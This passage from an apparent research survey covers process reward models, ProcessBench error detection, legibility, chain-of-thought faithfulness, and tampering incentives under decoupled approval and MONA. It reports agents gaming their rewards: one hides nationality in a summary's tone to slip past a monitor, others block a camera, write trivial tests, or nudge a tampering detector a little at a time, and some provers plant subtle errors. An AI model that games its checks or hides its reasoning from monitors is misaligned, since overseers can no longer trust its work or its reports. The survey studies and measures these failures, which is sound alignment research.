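$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

The F1 score prevents a model from scoring well by approving everything. For example, a PRM that the Qwen team trained on PRM800K approved 86.1% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions but found the first error in only 29.8% of the faulty ones, which gives an F1 of 44.3%. Its average F1 over the benchmark's four parts was 56.5%, compared with 31.5% for the published Math-Shepherd PRM and 87.9% for o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model with no special training for the task.

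### Errors behind correct answers

The most relevant cases for studying reasoning errors are the 521 ProcessBench solutions that contain a mistake but reach the correct final answer. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues reported how often various PRMs found these mistakes.

| PRM | GSM8K (7 cases) | MATH (94) | OlympiadBench (161) | Omni-MATH (259) | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen model trained on Math-Shepherd labels | 0.0% | 9.6% | 4.3% | 1.2% | 3.8% |
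| Qwen model trained on PRM800K | 42.9% | 50.0% | 31.7% | 28.2% | 38.2% |
| Improved Qwen PRM, 7B | 42.9% | 68.1% | 48.4% | 56.0% | 53.9% |
| Improved Qwen PRM, 72B | 28.6% | 76.6% | 62.7% | 64.5% | 58.1% |

The averages give the seven GSM8K cases as much weight as the 259 from Omni-MATH. If every case counts equally, the PRM trained on human labels found about 33% of the errors, and the two improved PRMs about 56% and 66%. The first two models in the table started from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, so their difference comes mostly from the training data. It is what one would expect from labels that depend on whether a solution can still reach the right answer. (The published Math-Shepherd PRM, which has a different base model, averaged 13.9%.)

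These results support human step labels over Monte Carlo labels, but the improved PRMs, trained on steps that a language model had checked, did better still. The accuracy of the step labels seems to matter more than whether a person supplied them.

PRMs also tend to be too lenient. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports that on PRMBench, another test of step judgement, the 7B Qwen PRM accepted 95.4% of correct steps but rejected only 30.7% of incorrect ones. The paper attributes this partly to unbalanced training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct, although most of the solutions are wrong, because a wrong solution usually begins with several correct steps. Agrawal and colleagues trained a PRM to score a correct step above an incorrect one in the same position. Some of the steps treated as incorrect were later steps from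 the same solution, which may be true but come too early. After this training, which needed no new human labels, the PRM accepted 47.1% of incorrect steps, down from 69.3%.

They also work out what leniency does to best-of-N. Suppose that a share $p$ of solutions are sound, and that a judge accepts all of these and a share $\alpha$ of the faulty ones. However many solutions it chooses from, the probability that its choice is sound never exceeds

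$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\alpha}$$

The formula helps explain how a mediocre judge could do well in DeepMind's study. After imitation, 88.6% of the correct-answer solutions were sound. A judge that accepted 36% of the faulty ones would reduce trace error from 11.4% to 4.4%, the figure for the ORM. The same judge would leave a trace error of about 28% on correct-answer solutions like those in ProcessBench's Omni-MATH set, of which only 48.2% are sound. This simple model ignores differences between problems, but it shows why we can infer little about harder maths from low trace error on GSM8K.

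### How best-of-N hides missed errors

Best-of-N gives credit for any solution with the right answer, so a PRM that misses faulty reasoning can score higher than one that detects it. Zhang and colleagues found signs of this when they trained PRMs on different kinds of labels.

| Source of the step labels | Training solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1% |
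| Language model as judge, same solutions | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5% |
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9% |

The first three rows rank in opposite orders on the two tests, although the best-of-8 differences are small. The Math-Shepherd data gave the worst results on both tests, so a PRM that misses errors is not necessarily good at best-of-N. *SAPO* (2026), a study of small reasoning models, likewise tested its reward models on both step accuracy and best-of-N, on the grounds that a correct final answer does not reliably indicate correct steps.

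Reward models with similar best-of-N results can differ greatly in how well they judge reasoning. The Qwen team's 72B ORM and PRM were only 0.4 points apart in best-of-8, but on ProcessBench the ORM scored 38.9% and the PRM 78.3%. DeepMind, by contrast, found that an ORM could stand in for a PRM. Harder problems can't fully explain the difference, because the Qwen ORM scored only 43.5% even on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench. To test the Qwen ORM on steps, the researchers had to show it partial solutions, although it normally gives one score to a complete response. DeepMind had trained its ORM to make a prediction after every step.

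Zhang and colleagues also found that some PRMs had started to behave like ORMs. The lowest step score has the most influence on a solution's overall score, whether that is the product or the minimum of the step scores. In four of the PRMs they tested, including Math-Shepherd's, the lowest score fell on the final step, which usually just states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. The researchers attribute the shift to developers' habit of tuning PRMs for best-of-N.

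Monte Carlo labels probably contribute too. They can mark an earlier wrong step as correct if a continuation from it still reaches the right answer, but they can't do this for a wrong final answer, because no steps remain to correct it. The clearest examples of failure in a PRM trained on such labels therefore come at the end of solutions.

Training on outcomes can produce the same shift, as Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, found. They started from the principle that a solution is wrong if any step is wrong. Their PRM estimated the probability $p_t$ that the solution contained an error by step $t$, and they trained the largest of these estimates to match the outcome. The PRM soon gave meaningful scores only at the end of a solution, because the complete text is enough to predict the outcome and the earlier scores can be ignored. They then replaced the maximum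 with a weighted average:

$$\hat p = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

Suspicious steps get the most weight, but every step gets some, so training has to adjust the earlier scores too. The result is close to the maximum when the temperature $\alpha$ is small and close to a plain average when it is large. Jia, Fang and colleagues report that the new PRM located errors better than earlier ones trained only on outcomes.

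### Learning to judge steps from outcomes

Recent work has revisited DeepMind's question of whether outcome labels can teach a model to judge steps. The results depend strongly on how the reward model works.

*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trains a language model on outcomes and scores a solution by how much more probable it is under the trained model than under a reference model. The same comparison can be made after any step to score that step. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the training brought no further improvement, but those labels were also derived from outcomes, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from human labels.

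Ordinary reward models often give meaningless scores partway through a response. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, tested models trained to score only complete responses. Given just the first half of two responses, they picked the better one 48% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Adding a training penalty for intermediate scores that differ from the final one raised this accuracy to as much as 88.9%. A reward model trained this way sharply lowered its score when a list of Fibonacci numbers contained 10 instead of 8. On ProcessBench, however, an 8-billion-parameter version trained on maths outcomes scored 44.9%, the best result among the outcome-trained models compared but far below the 78.3% of the much larger Qwen PRM.

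Gan and colleagues, who combined the two kinds of label, also concluded that step labels remain particularly important for finding errors. In their ProcessBench comparison, the Qwen PRM, which was trained on much more step supervision than their own model, did best overall.

A reward model that writes out its reasoning has since done better without being trained on any step labels. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model reason about a solution, label each step, and then predict whether the solution was correct. The model earned a reward of 1 if its prediction matched the known outcome and 0 otherwise, regardless of how it had labeled the steps. After training on 3,200 solutions, its ProcessBench score rose from 60.3% to 85.2%. That beat every trained PRM in the comparison, including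 the 72B Qwen PRM, and came close to o1-mini's 87.9%.

This looks like a modern version of DeepMind's result. The model can predict the outcome better if it checks the steps, so rewarding good predictions also encourages careful checking. It also started strong, scoring higher than the PRM trained on PRM800K even before training. But the written reasoning clearly mattered. Fan and colleagues trained a closely related 4B model on the same amount of data with two older outcome-only methods, which don't have the model write out an assessment, and it scored below 30%.

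They also give a condition for this to work. Let $Z$ be the written assessment, $Y$ the true step labels, $D$ the outcome, and $R$ what the model has computed before it starts writing. If the model predicts the outcome wrongly with probability $P_e$, then

$$I(Z;Y\mid R)\;\ge\;H(D\mid R)-H_b(P_e)-H(D\mid Y,R)$$

The left side is the information the assessment contains about the steps. On the right, $H(D\mid R)$ is the uncertainty about the outcome before the assessment, and $H_b(P_e)$ is the uncertainty that corresponds to the model's error rate. The last term is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if one knew exactly which steps were correct. If wrong steps often lead to right answers, this term is large and the guarantee is weak.

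A rough estimate from ProcessBench is that knowing only whether a solution contains an error leaves 0.11 bits of uncertainty about the outcome on GSM8K, but 0.70 on Omni-MATH, out of a possible 1 bit. The bound is therefore much weaker on olympiad problems, although the trained model still scored 80.0% on Omni-MATH.

That score doesn't measure how often the model found errors behind correct answers. To reach an F1 of 80.0%, a model must find the first error in at least two-thirds of the 759 faulty Omni-MATH solutions, or 506 of them. Since 500 of the 759 have wrong answers, a model could in principle reach that score while missing the errors in nearly all the faulty solutions with correct answers. *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark of problems in mathematics and engineering, tests for such errors directly, with a separate set of solutions that have correct results but flawed derivations.

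Fan and colleagues found smaller gains when they trained models to judge AI agents that use tools and talk to users over several turns. On average, accuracy at finding an agent's first error rose by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points, to between 45% and 49%. For one of the three models, accuracy fell by 3.2 points on questions that require combining facts from several documents. An agent can make a poor search and still complete its task, so the outcome is weaker evidence about each step than it is in maths.

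## Do approved steps show how the model reasons?

Lightman and colleagues expected process supervision to produce more interpretable reasoning. That could mean that the written steps are correct, legible (easy for a person to follow and check), or faithful (true to the computation that produced the answer). The experiments of 2022 and 2023 measured only correctness. Later work at OpenAI found that making solutions more legible can considerably reduce accuracy, even in grade-school maths. Tests of faithfulness suggest that many models can reach their answers without most of the steps they write.

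### Correct, legible and faithful steps

Suppose a model answers the face-mask question by writing that Tyrion uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day, and so 6 × 2 = 12 every two days. These steps are correct and legible. They are also faithful if the model worked out the six and then doubled it. But the model might have multiplied all the numbers in the question, because that often works in such problems, and then written the same steps as an explanation. The original solution, in which Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day", could even be more faithful if the model was combining numbers without regard to what they stood for.

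Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, similarly distinguish legibility from explanation. A legible solution lets a reader verify the answer, however the model found it. An explanation describes what the model did, right or wrong, and can be arbitrarily complex. They note that either is possible without the other.

DeepMind's trace error metric counts wrong steps, so it measures correctness. OpenAI's labelling rules called for steps that a person could verify easily, but Lightman and colleagues did not test whether people found the chosen solutions easier to check.

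Uesato and colleagues had reason to expect that process feedback would make models' reasoning somewhat easier to understand, because it selects for steps that people understand, while outcome feedback may reward strategies that are hard to follow. But they warned in 2022 that written traces "do not necessarily represent the model's internal reasoning process", because most of the reasoning happens in the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally. They thought this caution mattered most in domains where a model might deceive.

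A PRM's score depends only on the problem and the written steps, so it cannot show whether the generator used those steps to find the answer. Two generators that write the same solution get the same score, even if only one of them used the steps.

### Timed checks of grade-school solutions

Kirchner and colleagues tested legibility by training a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school math problems, using reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it began to solve each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, though they still reached the correct answer.

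The researchers then gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct. Every contractor saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions and worked for at most four hours, to limit learning and fatigue. The researchers excluded four people who did no better than chance, and collected 15,983 judgements. People made nearly twice as many errors on the highly trained model's solutions as on less optimised ones, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). Accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where a reader most needs to catch mistakes.

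This supports part of the 2023 argument, since training a generator on outcomes alone did make its reasoning harder to check. But the remedy Kirchner and colleagues tried used no step labels. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution's final answer was correct, which makes it a kind of ORM. The large model, the prover, earned reward for solutions the verifier rated highly, which had to be correct in its "helpful" role and incorrect in its "sneaky" role. Each new verifier also trained on the previous provers' solutions, so old ways of getting incorrect solutions past the verifier stopped working.

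After several rounds, contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as those of the model before training. But the prover had gained only half as much accuracy as the one trained on final answers alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the two accuracies as 60% and 80%. Using the same subtraction as for OpenAI's −5.8 points,

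$$\text{legibility tax} = 80 - 60 = 20 \text{ percentage points}$$

Unlike the 2023 figure, this one compares two trained generators, neither of which had learned from step labels. The 20-point gap therefore doesn't measure the tax from process supervision, but it does show that a method that makes reasoning more readable can have a large positive tax, even in mathematics. Kirchner and colleagues think their measurement may overstate the tax because they used the same text as both the model's working and its explanation to the reader.

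The verifier's size also mattered. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover performed well but its solutions were hard to read, and when the verifier was 10,000 times smaller, measured by compute, training became unstable. The researchers could not rule out poor tuning as the cause of the poor legibility, but they suspect that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier like itself. A capable verifier may also be able to follow text that people can't. Either of these last two explanations would matter for PRMs, since OpenAI built its large PRM and its generator from the same base model. Human step labels might still train such a PRM to give higher scores to text that people can follow, but the 2024 experiment did not test this.

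Clear presentation can also help a wrong solution pass. In one sneaky solution, Tom and Jerry must paint 1,150 square feet, and a $50 gallon of paint covers 400 square feet. The prover explained every step but gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. This error raised the paint needed from three gallons to four, and each person's share of the cost from $75 to $100. In a pilot test, ten contractors were worse at judging sneaky solutions from later rounds, although the order in which they saw the solutions may have affected the result.

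### Legibility without the loss of accuracy

Kim and Lee tried to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. They trained a solver only for correct answers, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier could check them. On 1,024 grade-school test problems, the solver scored 57.0% and the translator 56.9%. When they trained a single model with roughly the method Kirchner and colleagues had used, it scored 22.3%.

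Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check, although they observed that the text became shorter and more structured. They call a translation faithful if it has the same final answer as the solver's solution, and 99.8% of the translations met that standard. A translator could meet it while replacing every step of the solver's argument. This would be fine for a pupil who wants a good explanation, but a developer would learn little from it about how the solver worked. The tax disappears here because the model no longer has to reason in the legible text.

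Reasoning models, which write a long trace before they answer, don't necessarily become more legible as they improve. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected about 84,000 traces from 12 open models on MATH, graduate-level science questions and law-school logic puzzles. They gave a much weaker model progressively longer openings of each trace, recorded whether it reached the right answer each time, and averaged the results. A trace that skips the important steps scores badly on this measure, even if it is short and tidy.

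The more accurate models tended to write slightly less helpful traces, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh out of 12 for helpfulness. But Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the next most accurate, ranked first, so high accuracy does not rule out a helpful trace. The open reward models that Roytburg and colleagues tested did not track helpfulness, which suggests that a reward model can judge correctness without favouring text that a weaker reader can use. The weaker readers were language models, and people may need different things from a trace.

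### Does the answer depend on the steps?

A correct and orderly trace is what one would expect from a model that reasons step by step, and also from one that finds the answer first and explains it afterwards. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) therefore defines faithfulness by what happens when a researcher changes a step. Let $e_1$ be the problem, $e_2$ the written step and $f$ the model's answer. The two extreme cases are

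$$\text{step-by-step: } f(e_1,e_2)=g(e_2), \qquad \text{skip-step: } f(e_1,e_2)=h(e_1)$$

In the cafeteria problem, the model wrote 23 − 20 = 3 and then 3 + 6 = 9. Suppose a researcher changes the first result to 5 and lets the model continue. A model that relies on its steps will answer 11, while one that works directly from the problem will still answer 9. The test isn't perfect, because a model that corrects the planted error will also answer 9.

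*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports a test in which researchers removed individual steps from the reasoning of 16 leading models on GSM8K and other tasks. They counted a step as necessary if removing it changed the answer. In general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary. In OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, 74% to 88% were necessary on five of six tasks, and a single step on its own was almost never enough to recover the answer. On the sixth task, a set of medical questions, only 24% of o4-mini's steps were necessary.

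A low figure does not prove that the steps are false, because a capable model could use a written subtraction when it is there and redo it in its activations when it is deleted. But it does mean that a reader can't assume the answer depended on a particular line. The high figure for o4-mini also calls for some caution. Roytburg and colleagues point out that developers of proprietary reasoning models often provide only summaries of the reasoning. A test from outside may therefore not reach the text in which the model reasoned.

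Reasoning models may not always be more faithful, either. In the deletion test, Grok-4's steps on a sentiment task were necessary less often with its reasoning mode on than with it off. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models sometimes gave the same answer to two yes-or-no questions with opposite meanings, and supported it each time with a plausible argument. Reasoning models were generally more faithful in these tests, but not entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews earlier experiments, reports that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the trace.

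In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on artificial grade-school problems. A program generates each problem and records which quantities every step should use, so it can check the traces automatically. In one problem, the model must calculate the number of organs in a salt marsh from the number of manatees and the organs each manatee has. The researchers trained the models on problems of up to 15 operations and tested them on problems of up to 23. They varied only the traces in the training data. One model learned from correct traces, a second from traces for unrelated problems, and a third from traces with 10% of their tokens shuffled.

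| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| From unrelated problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| 10% shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |

The figures are accuracies on final answers. The model trained on unrelated traces never wrote a valid trace, yet it correctly answered nearly every problem of up to four operations. Its text was about the wrong problem, so it could not have described how the model found the answer. The model must have solved these short problems in its activations. At 15 operations its accuracy fell to 20%, not much better than the roughly 15% it would get by always answering zero. This suggests that models can solve short problems without meaningful steps but need them for long ones.

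None of the traces from the model trained on shuffled text passed the checker either. This is weaker evidence, because a strict checker can reject lightly scrambled steps that still carry useful information.

Even the model shown only correct traces sometimes wrote invalid ones. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of its correct answers followed an invalid trace, and over half of those traces had no mistake in form or arithmetic but used the wrong quantities. The checker rejects such a step even if the wrong quantity happens to have the right value, an error a person might overlook or forgive. Puduppully and colleagues stress that they measured whether a trace was a valid derivation, not whether it was a faithful record of the computation. For process supervision, this suggests that a model that writes good steps on familiar problems may not do so on harder ones.

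A correct answer is not a reliable sign of faithfulness either. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between its measures of unfaithfulness and whether the answer was correct, but it found that the step giving the answer was less faithful when the model was more uncertain about the answer, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.80. The paper compared faithfulness with the correctness of answers, not steps, so it does not establish whether traces that a PRM would approve are more likely to be faithful.

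### Approved reasoning and approved-looking text

When a developer trains a generator with step scores, the reward depends on the steps the generator writes. The generator can raise a low score by reasoning differently or by describing the same reasoning differently. Training therefore favors steps that people would approve of, whether or not they reflect the generator's reasoning.

The nonsensical line in the face-mask solution at least alerts the reader that something is wrong. A PRM should give that line a low score. A model trained on such scores might learn to reason in terms of masks per day, as the designers want. Or it might keep multiplying whatever numbers it finds and learn to write a sensible sentence around them. Trace error would fall in both cases, but in the second the reader would lose a clue about how the model works.

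OpenAI's 2023 experiments didn't create this pressure, because Lightman and colleagues left the generator unchanged. Researchers at OpenAI have since warned against strong training pressure on the chain of thought. Kirchner and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it might encourage a model to hide its intentions, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes a wider worry that changes in training could make reasoning less useful for detecting misbehaviour.

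A defender of process supervision can reply that marking a maths step wrong differs from penalising an expressed intention. A model can stop stating a bad intention and still act on it, because the action doesn't depend on the statement. But if a model uses the result of a written calculation in its next step, correcting the calculation also corrects the reasoning. Uesato and colleagues observed that wrong steps in maths usually make a correct answer less likely, so a model has little to gain from computing one thing and writing another.

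This reply is stronger for long problems, where models seem to need their steps, than for short ones, which a model may be able to solve without using the trace. It also fits some of OpenAI's labels better than others. A negative label for a false equation concerns the mathematics, but the rules also called for negative labels on true steps that took too long to verify. A generator could satisfy that rule by adding an explanation after it had found the result, and the explanation might be helpful without describing how the generator found the result.

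Researchers could settle the matter by training separate copies of one generator on final answers, ORM scores and PRM scores, then comparing them at similar accuracy. They could count wrong steps, time people checking the solutions, and edit or delete steps to see whether the answers change accordingly. The reply would gain support if PRM training made the steps more correct and the answers depended on them at least as much as before. If the steps looked better but the answers depended on them less, the generator would have learned mainly to write better explanations. The comparison should include problems too hard to solve without written steps, and tasks outside maths where a model could score well by a method its supervisors would reject.

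## Does step-by-step approval remove the incentive to tamper?

Outside maths, a model might score well by tampering with its feedback. Uesato and colleagues argued in 2022 that process feedback removes the incentive to do so. Their argument requires the training algorithm to give a step no credit for what happens after it. DeepMind's own PRM training met that condition, but much of the later training on step scores does not. When researchers tested the idea in 2025, agents that received step rewards under ordinary reinforcement learning still learned to undermine their own evaluation.

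### An assistant that changes its user

Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant that nudges its user towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If its developer trains it to maximise total satisfaction, training favours an early nudge because it improves later ratings. They also mention a longer-term worry that an agent could gain enough power to take over the feedback procedure completely.

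Now suppose that the user rates each action separately, and that training adjusts each action using only its own rating. The assistant can still change the user's preferences, but the better ratings that follow count towards later actions. The nudge itself earns only what the user thought of it at the time. The two training objectives are

$$\text{total reward: } \max_{a_t}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-t}\,r_j\right] \qquad \text{current approval only: } \max_{a_t}\ A(s_t,a_t)$$

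Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $s_t$ is the situation the agent takes it in, and $r_j$ is the reward at step $j$. The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. $A$ is the evaluator's approval of the action, which may take into account the action's predicted consequences. If the reward is this approval, setting $\gamma$ to 0 turns the first objective into the second.

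*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that can either show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob or leave him alone. Bob would rate the theories at −100 at first, but at +100 once they have converted him. Over three rounds they earn −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximises total reward converts him. A system that maximises only Bob's current approval counts just the −100 from the first showing, so it leaves him alone.

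If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he arrives, however, rewarding current approval still favours showing him more conspiracy content. Carroll and colleagues call a shorter horizon useful but imperfect, and warn that it can create other incentives to influence people.

A developer could instead keep the total-reward objective and penalise tampering. Uesato and colleagues object that this works only for detectable tampering. It is hard to measure whether a system has shifted its users' preferences, and many decisions that look harmless can together have a large effect.

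### Decoupled approval

Even when an agent gets no credit for later rewards, its action can affect its own rating if it takes effect before the rating arrives. For example, the agent might press a button that adds points to whatever score comes next. Having a person score every proposed action before the agent carries it out would prevent this, but it would be slow. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives a way to get a similar effect without the wait. The 2022 paper cites it for the formal version of its argument.

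In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, and the evaluator scores the other, called the query. Training uses only the query's score. If the action the agent carried out corrupts the scoring, the corruption changes the score of the query, which was drawn independently of that action.

Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the evaluator's true approval of the query, and $c$ the amount that tampering adds to the score. On average, training moves the policy in the direction

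$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]+\mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]$$

The term $\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)$ is the change in the agent's parameters that makes $k$ more likely. Its average is zero because the probabilities of all the actions add up to 1. The last term is therefore zero, and the policy changes, on average, as it would with honest feedback.

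The argument assumes that the evaluator knows the environment well enough that the action it approves of most at each step is also the best one in the long run. It also assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the score whatever the query is. "Self-aggrandizing" actions, which raise the score specifically for queries about themselves, break this second assumption. For example, an agent might persuade its evaluator that persuasion is good. The researchers think the assumption is too strong for many real settings.

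The experiments tested the method in a 3D game in which an agent collects apples. The game stores the feedback given to the agent as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. A network trained on the true rewards stood in for the human evaluator.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
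| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning on secure feedback | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the reduction in tampering occurred even without decoupling. The agent trained on approval of its own actions did not go looking for the blocks, but it threw them if they lay on its way to the apples. Decoupling reduced tampering to the rate of an agent that had nothing to gain from tampering. The two approval rows use a different learning algorithm from the ordinary agent. With an algorithm closer to the ordinary agent's, the tampering rates were 26% without decoupling and 12% with it.

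The detector's results support the objection to penalties. It caught every tampering episode by an agent that had not trained against it, but the agent that trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

### Which training methods meet the condition

DeepMind's 2022 training with a process reward model (PRM) removed the incentive to tamper. Uesato and colleagues treated each step as its own episode, so the generator learned from the candidate step that the PRM scored highest, regardless of what happened later in the solution. The PRM started from the weights of an outcome reward model, and the researchers picked the best of five training rounds by final-answer error. Some information about outcomes therefore still affected training, but no step earned a higher score because of what it led to.

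Other developers usually add up the step scores. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), for example, credits each token with the sum of the normalised scores from the current step onwards. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, call the sum the canonical form and replace it with the lowest of the current and later scores. Under both methods, a step's credit still depends on the scores of later steps.

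Suppose a generator can open a solution in two ways. Opening A scores 0.8, and the two steps after it score 0.5 each. Opening B scores 0.6, and the two steps after it score 0.9 each. Judging the opening by its own score favours A, but B scores higher on both the sum of the three steps (2.4 to 1.8) and their minimum (0.6 to 0.5). In maths, favouring B is usually desirable, because it may set the problem up better. But if the later steps scored well because B had made the judge more lenient, the sum and the minimum would reward that too.

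Monte Carlo labels fail for another reason. They score a step by how often a completer reaches the right answer from it, so even if training uses only the current step's score, that score reflects what happened after the step. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) rule out Math-Shepherd's labels because of this in *MONA*.

Tampering could not have affected the results of Uesato and colleagues (2022) or Lightman and colleagues (2023). A maths solution may fool a PRM, but it cannot alter the answer key, the labels or the PRM's weights. Neither study therefore tested whether step-by-step approval removes the incentive to tamper, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this about theirs.

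### MONA: a test where tampering pays

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind built three environments in which an agent can profit from corrupting its evaluation. Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), credits each action with only its own reward, but lets the evaluator consider the action's likely later effects when setting that reward. MONA aims to stop multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets an undeserved reward only by combining two or more actions. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, though it still has an incentive to make its current action look good.

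In each environment, they trained one agent with ordinary reinforcement learning and another with MONA, using exactly the same step rewards.

A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. In the first step, it earned reward for valid and correct tests, even if they covered little of the problem. The ordinary agent learned to write trivial tests and code that passed them. It earned more reward than the MONA agent, but its code did worse on hidden tests.

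The model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. In this artificial data, nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow 70% of the time. A monitor penalised summaries that revealed nationality. The ordinary agent got nearly every decision right without alerting the monitor, because it hid the nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Its performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationalities. The MONA agent stayed at about 70% accuracy, roughly the best possible without using nationality.

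On a small grid, an agent should push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees the box go in. An agent that blocks the camera first can push in a second box and score twice. Agents with a long enough planning horizon learned to do this, but the MONA agent did not. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the data released for a neural-network version, the ordinary agent hacked the reward 91.5% of the time. The MONA agent never did, and it behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

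The monitor in the loan test may matter less than it seems. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary agent still hid it. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training.

Both kinds of agent had the same step rewards, so the difference must come from whether training also credited a step with later rewards. The ordinary agents received process supervision in the usual sense and still tampered. Farquhar and colleagues explain that such training encourages a process that looks good and achieves a high outcome reward. This counts against calling process supervision "inherently safer", as OpenAI did, without specifying how the step scores are used to train the model.

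Another loan experiment bears on Monte Carlo labels because it used a frozen model in much the same role as Math-Shepherd's completer. The frozen model made the loan decision from each summary, and the researchers used the result as the approval for that summary. The hacking came back even though they still trained the agent one step at a time. The agent put the nationality into the summary's tone, and the frozen model responded to it.

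### What MONA costs

A MONA agent cannot learn to prefer a good strategy if its evaluator does not recognize the strategy's value. Farquhar and colleagues expect that a move like AlphaGo's Move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA. The loss in performance depends on the evaluator. They prove that MONA finds the best policy when approval is ideal, and that it does at least as well as an expert when approval is based on how well the expert would do from that point on.

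In the programming environment, MONA's alignment tax was positive when measured by the tests that the agent wrote and negative when measured by the hidden tests.

MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks. In the programming environment, the agent could pass its tests by writing code that listed the expected answer to each one, and the researchers used a penalty for long code to discourage this. An agent trained with MONA could still find a longer hack by chance if every step looked good. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025 because they thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

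### Judging an action before its effects are known

The evaluator has to predict whether an action will turn out well, which is the difficulty Byrnes raised with his question to the bolt supplier. A reader of *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah's blog post about the paper, asked whether the agent would just learn actions that look good to its judges and accomplish nothing. One reply was that evaluators can correct small misjudgements. An evaluator might wrongly approve a click on a restaurant's menu when the task is to book a table, but would then approve going back. That works when a mistake shows up at once and is easy to undo, so it doesn't help much with an aeroplane bolt.

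There is little evidence on imperfect evaluators. In the camera environment, Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval and could still get good behaviour, though heavy noise required a longer planning horizon. Heath replaced perfect approval with simple classifiers trained on sample runs. The best agent never hacked the reward, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. This was a small pilot, with at most 3,072 training steps compared with about a million in the original work, and mostly one run per setting. The absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety because an agent that rarely accomplishes anything has little opportunity to tamper.

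Uesato and colleagues suggested supporting evaluators with expert advice, better tools, and AI assistance such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. A commenter on the blog post sketched how debate could work for reasoning traces. Two AI debaters would argue over which of two possible next steps was better until a person was convinced, and the person would mark down any leap they couldn't follow. The commenter thought it was clearly easier to fool someone about the result of a weeks-long task than about a single step.

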